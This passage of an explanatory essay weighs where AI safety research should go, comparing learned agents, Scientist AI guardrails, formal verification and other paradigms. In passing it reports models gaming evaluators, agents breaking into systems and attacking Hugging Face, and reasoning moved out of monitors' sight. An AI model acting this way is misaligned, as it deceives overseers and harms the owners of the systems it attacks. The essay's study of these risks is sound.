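This calculation treats the work that carries over as a substitute for direct work, but that work may not address every part of the problem. Byrnes, for instance, thinks that brain-like AGI needs a reward function with effects like those of human sympathy, and better monitoring of language models would not supply one. Suppose this separate problem accounts for half of the 3.0 and all 20 researchers work on it, with no handicap. Their work is then worth 1.5 / 20 = 0.075 per person, about ten times the value of work on learned agents. A list of the problems that current research misses is therefore more informative than the overall percentage that carries over.

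### Christiano's case for prosaic AGI

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, made an influential argument for working on the current paradigm. He wrote that prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without fundamentally new techniques, should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. He claimed only that the chance of anyone building it was more than 10%.

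A low probability was enough because he also considered timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, since fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. He considered prosaic AGI the most plausible way for it to arrive that soon. If there is a 10% chance of prosaic AGI within 15 years and a 90% chance of something else later, the early case gets a weight of 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 and the later case gets 0.90 × 1 = 0.9.

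Christiano also thought that researchers lost little by starting before they knew the details. Suppose several designs are possible, each requires completely different safety work, and the most likely has a 25% chance of being the right one. A researcher who works on that design has a 25% chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would raise that to 100%, making her at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. In the running example, learned agents have a probability of 60%, so the factor is at most 1.7. For someone who works on brain-like AGI, at 15%, the factor is 6.7. The limit applies only if researchers can already describe the most likely design well enough to work on it.

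Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed people would first need to understand intelligence much more deeply, and would be in serious trouble if they built AGI without that understanding. If these researchers were right, adding safety researchers to the leading paradigm would achieve little, however large its expected loss.

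Christiano replied that nobody should be confident of this, because a claim that a problem has no solution covers every approach anyone might ever try. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be very valuable. It would mean that developers could not catch up on alignment after building AGI, so people would have to coordinate to avoid building it. The evidence would also make them more willing to do so.

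Some of MIRI's staff did work on learned systems. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, all then at MIRI, surveyed eight research areas for aligning increasingly capable learning systems. In a talk that became the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor explained that this agenda assumed future AI would probably resemble more powerful versions of existing systems.

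### What happened to the two positions

Christiano's bet on the paradigm has done well, although today's leading systems rely more on imitating human text than he expected. In a ten-year retrospective on *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) describes Christiano's approach as "more or less the standard way of thinking" in AI safety.

But the head start has not produced a solution. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" and a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He does not think the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution while they rapidly improve.

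MIRI has become more pessimistic. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, summarised its view as "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem" in a remark quoted under Kwa's essay. In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called for an international halt to developing superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

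Neither record settles whether prosaic AGI can be aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety work at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. In a December 2025 interview, he told Rob Wiblin that researchers can already make progress on the underlying problems, such as overseeing systems more capable than people. Wiblin questioned his optimism, and the two discussed why success with current models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

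Apparent progress may partly reflect models' ability to recognise tests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants to see.

The two camps now agree more about policy than they did about research. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His proposal is narrower than the halt MIRI wants, but both reflect the view that safety research may not finish in time. For someone choosing a research topic, the past decade supports Christiano's view of which systems to study and gives some support to MIRI's view of how hard the problem is.

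### The paradigmatic gap

Christiano expected alignment work on prosaic AGI to be useful even if a different kind of AGI came first, because the two kinds would probably share many techniques. Jon Gauthier, then a doctoral student at MIT, questioned this in 2018 because safety methods may depend so heavily on present technology that they become useless when it changes. He called this problem a "paradigmatic gap".

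His example was transport in the 1890s, when New York had more than 100,000 working horses. Their manure was a serious threat to public health, and a sensible planner might have spent years on better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem but introduced exhaust fumes, which planners had not been working on. Some dangers remained, since both horses and cars can hit pedestrians, but the solutions that save lives today, such as airbags and traffic lights, are very different from those for runaway horses.

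Gauthier listed features of machine learning that safety researchers took for granted, such as training a system before releasing it, rewarding its actions, and adjusting its parameters in small steps. He expected most of these features to be obsolete within decades. He wanted researchers to ask whether each safety method would still work without a given feature, not to stop safety research.

Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, safety researchers then at DeepMind, went through the list at a conference later that year. They rated each assumption from 1 to 10 on how much safety work relied on it and on how likely it was to hold for general AI. They stressed that these were quick, intuitive judgements.

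| Assumption | How much safety work relies on it | Whether it will hold for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns from some kind of reward signal | Strongly | They would be very surprised if it did not |
| The system chooses from a list of separate actions | Strongly | Not a strong expectation, but Krakovna thought researchers could adapt |
| Training ends before release, and the environment's rules stay fixed | Useful for early versions of a method | Researchers could probably do without it |
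| Learning adjusts a fixed set of parameters in small steps | Little, for work on choosing good objectives | Less important for that reason |
| The system is separate from its environment | A lot | Moderately likely |

Krakovna and Leike thought a planner in the horse era could still have done useful work. The planner might have imagined very fast horses and come up with seat belts or highways without pedestrians. The planner would also have worried about some things that turned out to be harmless, such as the effect of high speed on the human body, but Krakovna and Leike thought preparing early was worth some misplaced worry.

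Eight years later, most of the features on Gauthier's list are still standard. Developers still train neural networks by small adjustments and usually stop training before release. The paradigm has been stable so far, but that doesn't show it will last for decades. This stability also means that Gauthier's worry has not yet been fully tested.

Smaller changes offer some evidence that safety methods can carry over from one kind of system to another. In 2017 safety researchers including Christiano and Leike trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method on a very different kind of system, training language models to follow instructions, and it became a standard part of training chatbots.

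Some methods for looking inside models also work across architectures, which are the ways networks arrange their units and connections. Most language models use the transformer architecture. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose applied three transformer methods to recurrent networks, which carry a compressed memory from one word to the next. The methods steer a model's output, read its predictions before the final layer, and recover knowledge that it has learned to misreport. Most of them worked, and the researchers could improve some of them by using the compressed memory.

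Monitoring a model's written reasoning is more fragile. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that this method depends on models thinking in words. Researchers at Meta had already shown in late 2024 that a language model could do part of its reasoning in strings of numbers instead. If developers adopted such designs widely, there would be much less written reasoning to monitor.

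These changes all happened within neural networks, so they are small compared with a move to brain-like AGI, but they suggest that spillover depends on what a method needs from a system. Tests of behaviour, limits on access and secure computers need very little, so they should apply to most paradigms. Reading a model's words requires a model that reasons in language, and Byrnes's concern about reward functions applies whether or not the model does. Someone making the estimate could replace the example's single 30% with a separate figure for each method, although these figures would still be judgements.

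### Critch's scores for ten research areas

After choosing a paradigm, a funder still has to decide which research to support. In 2020 Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind MIRI's agenda for learned systems, gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much each helps to prevent AI risks comparable to human extinction, how much a researcher would learn from it, how neglected it was, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

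| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
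| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Computational social choice studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into a decision. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents and their choices. Out-of-distribution robustness is a system's ability to handle situations unlike its training data.

Critch gave robustness and preference learning low scores, even though both help AI systems do what people want, because he expected companies to pay for this research anyway to make their products reliable. He thought faster progress would mainly lead companies to release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to prepare. He also worried that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, whereas he expected the greatest dangers to come from interactions among many people and many systems.

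Interpretability scored highly because it helps developers judge their own systems and could help rival institutions understand each other's. Critch argued that technical research can also make regulation possible. Companies can easily call a demand unreasonable if meeting it would take ten years of research, but this is harder when a published solution exists.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Christiano argued that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, when deciding whether to release a product, so better methods would make the released systems more reliable as well as allowing earlier release. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that progress mostly changes the release date. Christiano also said that alignment research helps directly, because developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely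 to release capable systems that pursue something nobody wants.

Shah thought preference learning and robustness were among the best ways to meet the demands Critch cared about. A regulator might require, for example, that AI systems never deceive people into thinking they are human. Developers would need to specify that behaviour, train for it and make sure it held in new situations. Another commenter, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, doubted that regulation needed to wait for technical research. Regulators already require medical device makers to document their development process and submit to audits, and could require the same of AI developers.

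Much of the disagreement is about which risk matters most. Critch's scores make more sense for passive loss of control, especially if many systems interact. For active loss of control, the robustness score looks too low. In 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, which no company wanted, and strong commercial incentives were not enough to prevent it.

It is too early to judge Critch's forecasts for 2030, and he did not tie his scores to headcounts or budgets that anyone could check. His prediction that preference learning would no longer be neglected has already come true, since companies now use it to train chatbots. Interpretability has also moved in the direction he expected, and leading AI companies now have teams dedicated to it. Agent foundations may be more neglected than he forecast, because he credited MIRI with about half of the world's progress in the field, and MIRI stopped supporting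 its team in 2024. Multi-agent systems are harder to judge, because many companies now build teams of agents, but that doesn't show that many people study how to keep them safe.

The forecasts would change a funder's choices. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect is crude, but with the 2020 figures it ranks interpretability second, at 48, behind accountability at 56. With the 2030 forecasts, interpretability drops to 16 and ties for fifth. Critch expected to become less enthusiastic about the field if commercial or military goals came to dominate it.

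### When to do the work

Neglect changes over time, so marginal value depends partly on when a researcher does the work. If someone demonstrated a promising form of brain-like AGI, hundreds of researchers might start working on its safety. They might then make the same discoveries a researcher could make today, only a few years later. Cotton-Barratt points out that the value of research is often only the benefit of having a result sooner, which can be much smaller than the value of the result itself.

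Another reason to wait is that systems are harder to study before they are built. A year of direct work on brain-like AGI might achieve ten times as much once a prototype exists. But waiting makes sense only if there is enough time to do that work between the prototype and dangerous systems. If Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years for that interval is right, nearly all useful safety work would have to happen before a prototype exists.

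Short deadlines also affect the choice of projects on learned agents. Patel reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, a three-year project would have about a 30% chance ((2/3)³) of finishing before such a system exists, and a six-month project would have about an 82% chance. The longer project would need to be almost three times as valuable to be the better choice. Christiano is very uncertain about the pace and thinks full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years, so a funder has reason to support some projects of each length.

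If AI systems will soon do much of the safety research, people should avoid spending time on problems that those systems could solve quickly and safely later. They cannot postpone research on whether to trust the systems' results, because they would need it before relying on them. This favours work on learned agents, which are the most likely to do the research and might also design the next paradigm.

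## Making a risky paradigm safe or building a safer one

A funder who decides that learned agents are the greatest danger still has to decide whether to pay for research that makes them safer or help a less risky kind of AI replace them. Replacement works only if the alternative is safer, is ready in time and attracts users, and each of the main proposals has difficulty meeting at least one of these conditions.

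### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether a software update will shut down the monitors in a hospital ward. One theory, with a probability of 70%, implies a 1% chance of a shutdown, and another, with a probability of 30%, implies a 20% chance. The inference machine takes their weighted average: (0.70 × 1%) + (0.30 × 20%) = 6.7%. A system that used only the more probable theory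 would answer 1%.

Weighing every possible theory would take far too much computing, so Bengio and his co-authors plan to train a neural network to approximate the result. Scientist AI would therefore still be machine learning, and its main difference from a learned agent is that the trained network would estimate probabilities instead of acting. They expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the one correct answer, and so make it safer, whereas they think larger agents are more dangerous.

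Proponents of Scientist AI worry that today's models can pick up unintended goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by learning what earns reward. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains how the design would keep a model from picking up goals in either way.

To prevent imitation, developers would convert most of the training text into records of who said what. "Red is the best color" would become a record that a certain person wrote those words. They would enter only measurements, the output of computer programs and proved results as facts. The network would have to estimate whether people's claims were true, treating the truth as a possible cause of what they wrote.

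To keep the system from developing goals through reward, its training would never depend on what happens after it gives an answer. In LawZero's example, a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict a World Cup match correctly can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. A network that learns only from a fixed set of past data is not rewarded for making its predictions come true. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

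### The guardrail

LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail that blocks dangerous answers or actions. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that estimate, separate code queries the predictor for the probability of serious harm if the user sees it. That probability is 30%, so the code withholds the 55% estimate.

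The formal version compares this with the risk of staying silent. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

**Withhold if log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α**

If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the difference in log-odds would be ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 3.7. Log-odds make the rule sensitive to rare disasters. If the chance of harm rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the difference is 4.6, which is larger than for the toxin.

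Small increases can add up. If α is 0.5, twenty answers that each add 0.4 would all pass, but together they would multiply the odds of harm by about 3,000. The designers therefore set a second limit for the whole series of answers.

The same check could apply to another company's agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty, and the agent may install the patch only if these estimates meet thresholds that people have set. The paper recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

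### How strong the safety argument is

A guardrail helps only if the predictor inside it is honest. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that it probably would be. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the risk of a chosen harmful event above an agreed limit. To do this, it would have to understate the danger in many answers that all fit together. They sort possible predictors into groups with about the same training score, and prove a bound:

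**P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R**

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in 10,000.

The argument depends mostly on C. A small R is not very reassuring by itself, because training can find rare kinds of network. It reliably produces networks that can write English, for example, though almost no random network can. Bengio and his co-authors answer that training rewards good English but would not reward danger, since the consequences of an answer would never affect the training. Dangerous predictors could then become more common only by accident, if some trait that training does favour happened to come with hidden goals. Skill at planning might be such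 a trait, because a network needs to model planners to predict them. They assume that this effect is small and give reasons, but nobody has measured it in a working system.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists what the argument doesn't cover, including honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last of these is a serious gap. According to the 2025 paper, someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal, acting on the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Nothing in the predictor's training would stop this, so preventing it would take a guardrail, good security or the law.

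### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published theory and some experiments, but no working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper specifies what converting the training text must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for doing it. This is a large omission, because the defence against imitation depends on the conversion. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the system could learn from the same kind of data as current models once developers had modified that data.

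LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. Its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, then asked the model which sentence it had been processing at the time. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods add similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. The finding is useful to anyone who tests learned agents, but it does not show that Scientist AI would work.

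LawZero's resources have grown quickly. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that it had about 40 staff in July and planned to have 100 within a year. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip designer NVIDIA. In September, Canada and Germany backed LawZero with 300 million Canadian dollars, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), although LawZero describes the commitment as "up to" that amount. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

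Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail for other companies' models, and it has not decided whether to build a full alternative to them. So it is mainly trying to make the leading paradigm safer for now, but may later try to replace it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

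A guardrail that estimates probabilities can be wrong. David Dalrymple and his co-authors, who include Bengio, set a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave, including every future effect that matters for safety
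- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of what must not happen
- **Verifier:** a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it does not

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification requires that blood sugar never fall dangerously low. The verifier then checks the controller against every combination of meals and exercise that the model allows. The model needs only the detail relevant to its use, so it can leave out most of the world. Where the facts are uncertain, it should overestimate the danger, which here might mean treating the patient as unusually sensitive to insulin.

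Guaranteed safe AI can still use neural networks. An opaque network could design the controller and even write the proof, because a simple program can check a finished proof regardless of what wrote it. The approach could therefore make a risky paradigm safe to use, as long as people accept only outputs that pass the check.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, while most of the dangers people worry about are physical. To prove something about the physical world, the verifier needs an accurate model and accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody has either for something as complicated as a human body. Dickson concludes that the strongest available guarantees will cover only rough approximations of the world over short periods. In the insulin example, the proof would not protect a patient who takes a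 new drug that the model leaves out.

Cautious assumptions help when engineers know which facts they are unsure of. A device can also detect readings that the model rules out and switch to a simple safe mode. An insulin pump, for example, could stop delivery and sound an alarm. Neither remedy works well for a general-purpose agent. Its actions could affect almost anything, and assumptions cautious enough to cover every possibility would probably forbid most useful actions. "Do not undermine human control" is also much harder to write as a specification than a limit on blood sugar.

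### What proofs about software cover

Dickson's objection is weakest for software, which already consists of symbols. The main obstacle there has been labour. Proving the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write proofs that a computer can check, which could greatly reduce the labour needed.

Making it less work to prove software correct would matter for loss of control. In 2026, agents broke into computers they were not supposed to reach, and software with fewer flaws gives them fewer ways in.

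Such proofs can cover much less than the word "verified" may suggest. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error may hold only for inputs up to a set size. It does not rule out a stolen password, a fault in the chip, or a program that works as written but does the wrong thing. It also would not have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

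These proofs make a learned agent's surroundings harder to attack. None of them is about the behaviour of a neural network, so they don't show what the agent will try to do.

### Public money for neurosymbolic systems

Some advocates of a safer paradigm want governments to pay for it. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* proposed that the United States spend $1.5 billion over five years on neurosymbolic AI for safety-critical uses, where a failure could hurt people or the environment. It also recommended a national research institute for one such use, with an initial $80–100 million over five years. One group at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would plan research on how to evaluate these systems. Another would consider whether they need "autonomy readiness levels", which grade how well a system can act alone as circumstances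 change.

The institute, a think tank in Washington, focuses mainly on reliability. It argues that current models are too unpredictable for safety-critical work, that people cannot interpret them well enough, and that operators cannot intervene in their internal workings while they run. These problems overlap with the conditions for loss of control, but making a medical device reliable is different from making an agent that accepts shutdown.

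The proposal would help most if funding required the symbolic part to make the important decisions. Without that requirement, a language model that sometimes runs a program could qualify. The new evaluation methods could test for this, for instance by checking whether the symbolic part can veto the network.

The $1.5 billion is also modest, at $300 million a year, when technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions on hardware in early 2025. It is too little to build a rival to general-purpose language models, but it could produce better systems for a few uses that the leading companies neglect.

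### Whole brain emulation and the order of arrival

An older debate was about which kind of advanced AI should come first. In the early 2010s, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, then at the organisation that became MIRI, made a case for whole brain emulation as a safer route. A copy of a known, trustworthy person would start with human values, which nobody knows how to program. Such copies could also run faster than a biological brain and use the extra time to work out how to build other kinds of AI safely.

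In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took this idea seriously but pointed out two problems. First, even after brain emulation succeeded, people or the emulations would probably go on to build more capable AI of another kind, so the world would go through two risky transitions. Second, scientists have to learn a great deal about how brains work before they can copy one, and somebody might use that knowledge to build brain-inspired AI before emulation is ready. Bostrom thought this AI might be less safe than AI designed from scratch, because its builders could copy the brain's methods without fully understanding them, and without copying anyone's values.

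A made-up example illustrates how much the second problem matters. Suppose that building advanced AI without emulation carries a 10% risk of losing control. If emulation comes first, the emulations carry a 3% risk, and the later transition, with their help, carries a 5% risk. The total risk is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95), or about 7.9%, so emulation looks better. But suppose that brain-inspired AI carries a 20% risk, and that pushing for emulation has a 50% chance of producing brain-inspired AI first. The average risk of the push is then about 14%, which is worse than the 10% risk without it. The push lowers the risk only if the chance of producing brain-inspired AI first is below about 18%.

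A funder could support the parts of neuroscience that help safety more than they help capability. Byrnes would prefer researchers to understand innate social drives first. That knowledge might help them design a safe reward function for brain-like AGI without making the AGI much easier to build.

The debate has lost urgency because human emulation is very unlikely within the next few years. Bostrom's point still applies to other alternatives, such as Scientist AI, which would need an excellent world model. A developer who copied that model without the restrictions could use it to make agents plan better.

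### When a safer paradigm lowers the total risk

A safer paradigm reduces risk only where people use it instead of the dangerous one. If risk is spread evenly over use, the calculation is simple:

**Share of total risk removed = share of use displaced × reduction in risk there**

Suppose an alternative is 90% less risky than learned agents but displaces only 10% of their use. It would reduce the expected loss from learned agents by 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%, from 6.0 to 5.46 in the running example. Making every learned agent 10% safer would reduce it slightly more.

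The table compares several strategies, again with invented figures.

| Strategy | Share of risk it reaches | Reduction there | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer paradigm wins 10% of use | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Law requires the safer paradigm for half of all use | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Developers put a guardrail on 60% of agents | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Nearly all developers adopt slightly safer training | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

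These figures assume that each project succeeds. If the safer paradigm has only a one-in-five chance of working, its average contribution is 1.8% without the law and 9% with it.

Displacement can achieve even less when the danger is high and there are several developers. If four developers each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one does is about 94%. If one of them switches to a perfectly safe paradigm, that chance falls only to about 88%.

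An alternative must therefore be competitive, or rules must favour it. LawZero argues that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is right, many customers want an agent that will finish a job, which a system that only makes predictions won't do. Bengio and his co-authors themselves cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and argue that competition between companies and between countries favours the most autonomous systems.

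Guardrails avoid much of this problem because customers can keep their agents, but they also have drawbacks. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions before it takes them. The tests covered seven models in two environments. Relying more heavily on prediction did not steadily improve safety, and it could make agents complete fewer tasks and cost much more to run.

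Predictions of danger were considerably worse over longer horizons, where an agent's plan to escape control would matter most. Some of the safety benefit remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so it cannot have come entirely from foresight. Perhaps any extra check makes an agent more cautious. Agents also sometimes broke safety rules even after the researchers had verified the predictions.

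These guardrails were not Scientist AI, and a predictor with better-calibrated probabilities might do better. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that an accurate predictor would not be enough. The guardrail also needs the power to block an action, as LawZero's would have, because an agent may ignore advice. Careful developers may also be the most willing to install a guardrail. If the 60% of agents with a guardrail account for only 30% of the risk, a guardrail that removes 40% of their risk reduces the total by 12% instead of 24%.

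**Regulation** could make up for a safer paradigm's lower performance by requiring that paradigm for certain uses or by restricting the riskier one, as Michael Cohen's proposed ban on the most capable long-term planning agents would. The rules would have to cover most serious competitors, or the risky work would move elsewhere. Bengio and his co-authors think that only global coordination can end the race, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely. A funder therefore has a reason to support a safer paradigm before it is competitive, since lawmakers can more easily forbid a dangerous product when a usable substitute exists.

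A substitute can also pressure the leading developers to improve. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles".

Safer methods have already succeeded in **narrow uses**. Engineers used mathematical proofs to develop the safety-critical software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which has run without drivers since 1998. Trains have a limited set of possible movements, the specification is fairly clear, and an accident would be serious enough to justify the work. A safer paradigm for such uses does not have to match a language model at everything. It can also remove a larger share of the risk than its share of uses. If 5% of uses account for 40% of the risk, a paradigm that is 90% safer and takes over all of them removes 36% of the total risk.

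The gain would be smaller for active loss of control, because an agent can attack a power grid without having been given permission to run it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a hacking benchmark and had no legitimate role in the company's systems. Replacing learned agents inside critical systems would prevent accidents there, but protecting those systems from outside agents would also require software that is hard to break into.

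## How safety effort is divided, and objections to ranking by paradigm

The earlier examples of marginal value used invented headcounts. Real counts of papers and people exist, but they group the work mainly by topic. The Cambridge and Valencia project made the main attempt to group it by paradigm.

### The 2020 publication study

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017 in AI Topics, an AAAI archive that automatically collects news, blog posts and research papers. About 11,000 were research papers, and most of the rest came from the media. The researchers searched the titles, abstracts and other metadata for words that indicate a technique or an artefact, such as "perceptron" for neural networks. Using another list of more than 100 safety terms, they identified about 21,000 documents, of which only about 1,500 were research papers.

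The team sorted the safety terms into 22 categories, which fall roughly into five groups:

- control: confinement, switching a system off, self-modification, and supervision at scale
- goals and learning: specifying values, faulty rewards, unsafe exploration, and changes in circumstances ("problem shift")
- dependability: reliability, interpretability, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to cause errors
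- misuse and conflict: malicious use, negligence, autonomous weapons, manipulation, fake content, and races for power
- people and society: trust and accountability, privacy, dependence on AI, moral dilemmas, and the moral status of machines

Safety papers followed the fashions of AI research after a delay.

| Technique or artefact | Peak in all AI research | Peak in safety research |
|---|---|---|
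| Knowledge representation and reasoning | mid-1980s | early 1990s |
| Extractors, including expert systems | late 1980s | early 1990s |
| Planning and scheduling | late 1990s | a few years later |
| Agents | late 1990s | early 2000s |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimated the delay at roughly five years and concluded that safety researchers react to a paradigm once it is established, instead of anticipating its problems. The evidence for the exact figure is weak, because 1,500 papers over 48 years is only about 31 a year and the team read the peaks off smoothed curves. People also start writing about reliability and privacy when a technology comes into use, so part of the delay may be the time it takes research to reach users.

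The team also counted how often each technique and each safety problem appeared together in research papers from 2010 to 2018. Reliability was the most common problem by far. Adversarial attacks appeared only with neural networks, and value alignment only with reinforcement learning. Few papers connected safety with evolutionary or Bayesian methods. Reinforcement learning had no link to unsafe exploration, which was the strangest gap because an agent that learns by trial and error can do harm while it explores.

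That gap probably came from the database. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023 and found that safe reinforcement learning was one of four main clusters. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had warned that AI Topics might not cover the places where such work appears. An apparent gap in a database is a reason to search other sources before funding work to fill it.

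### Papers since 2020

The most recent large count, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. To count as safety research, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
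| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers: interpretability (761), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults (422), and alignment training (398). Agent foundations has 37 papers. Only 14 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, and two about control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to defeat them. The topics closest to active loss of control are among the smallest, although interpretability and alignment training could also reduce that risk.

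These counts depend heavily on the definition of safety research. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition than Silva, in which the biggest topics are information hazards and discrimination, and reports about 600 safety papers at top conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Silva's totals leave at most 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 together. Safety research therefore grew at least tenfold between 2022 and 2025 by Silva's definition, but little more than threefold by the broader one.

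Whether the five-year lag still holds depends on which date counts as the start of a paradigm. Neural networks took over image recognition in 2012, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial attacks on them a year later. For language models, the sharpest rise in safety's share of papers began in 2024, about four years after GPT-3 showed what such models could do but only one or two years after ChatGPT brought them to the public. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also finds that safety and robustness had the steepest growth of any AI research topics between 2020 and 2025.

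Safety research on teams of agents looks slower. Silva counted 19 papers on multi-agent safety in six years, and in 2026 hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together. Conference counts exaggerate the delay somewhat, because papers take months to appear and AI companies publish much of their safety work elsewhere. Safety research still tends to lag behind use, but not reliably by five years. Even a one-year lag could be too long for brain-like AGI if Byrnes is right about how fast it would advance.

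### People and money

In September 2025, roughly 620 people worked full-time at organisations focused on technical AI safety, and about 490 at those working on policy, advocacy and similar matters. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. These are informal estimates, based largely on the organisations' websites.

| Main focus of the organisation | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 120 |
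| Evaluations | 100 |
| Language model safety | 80 |
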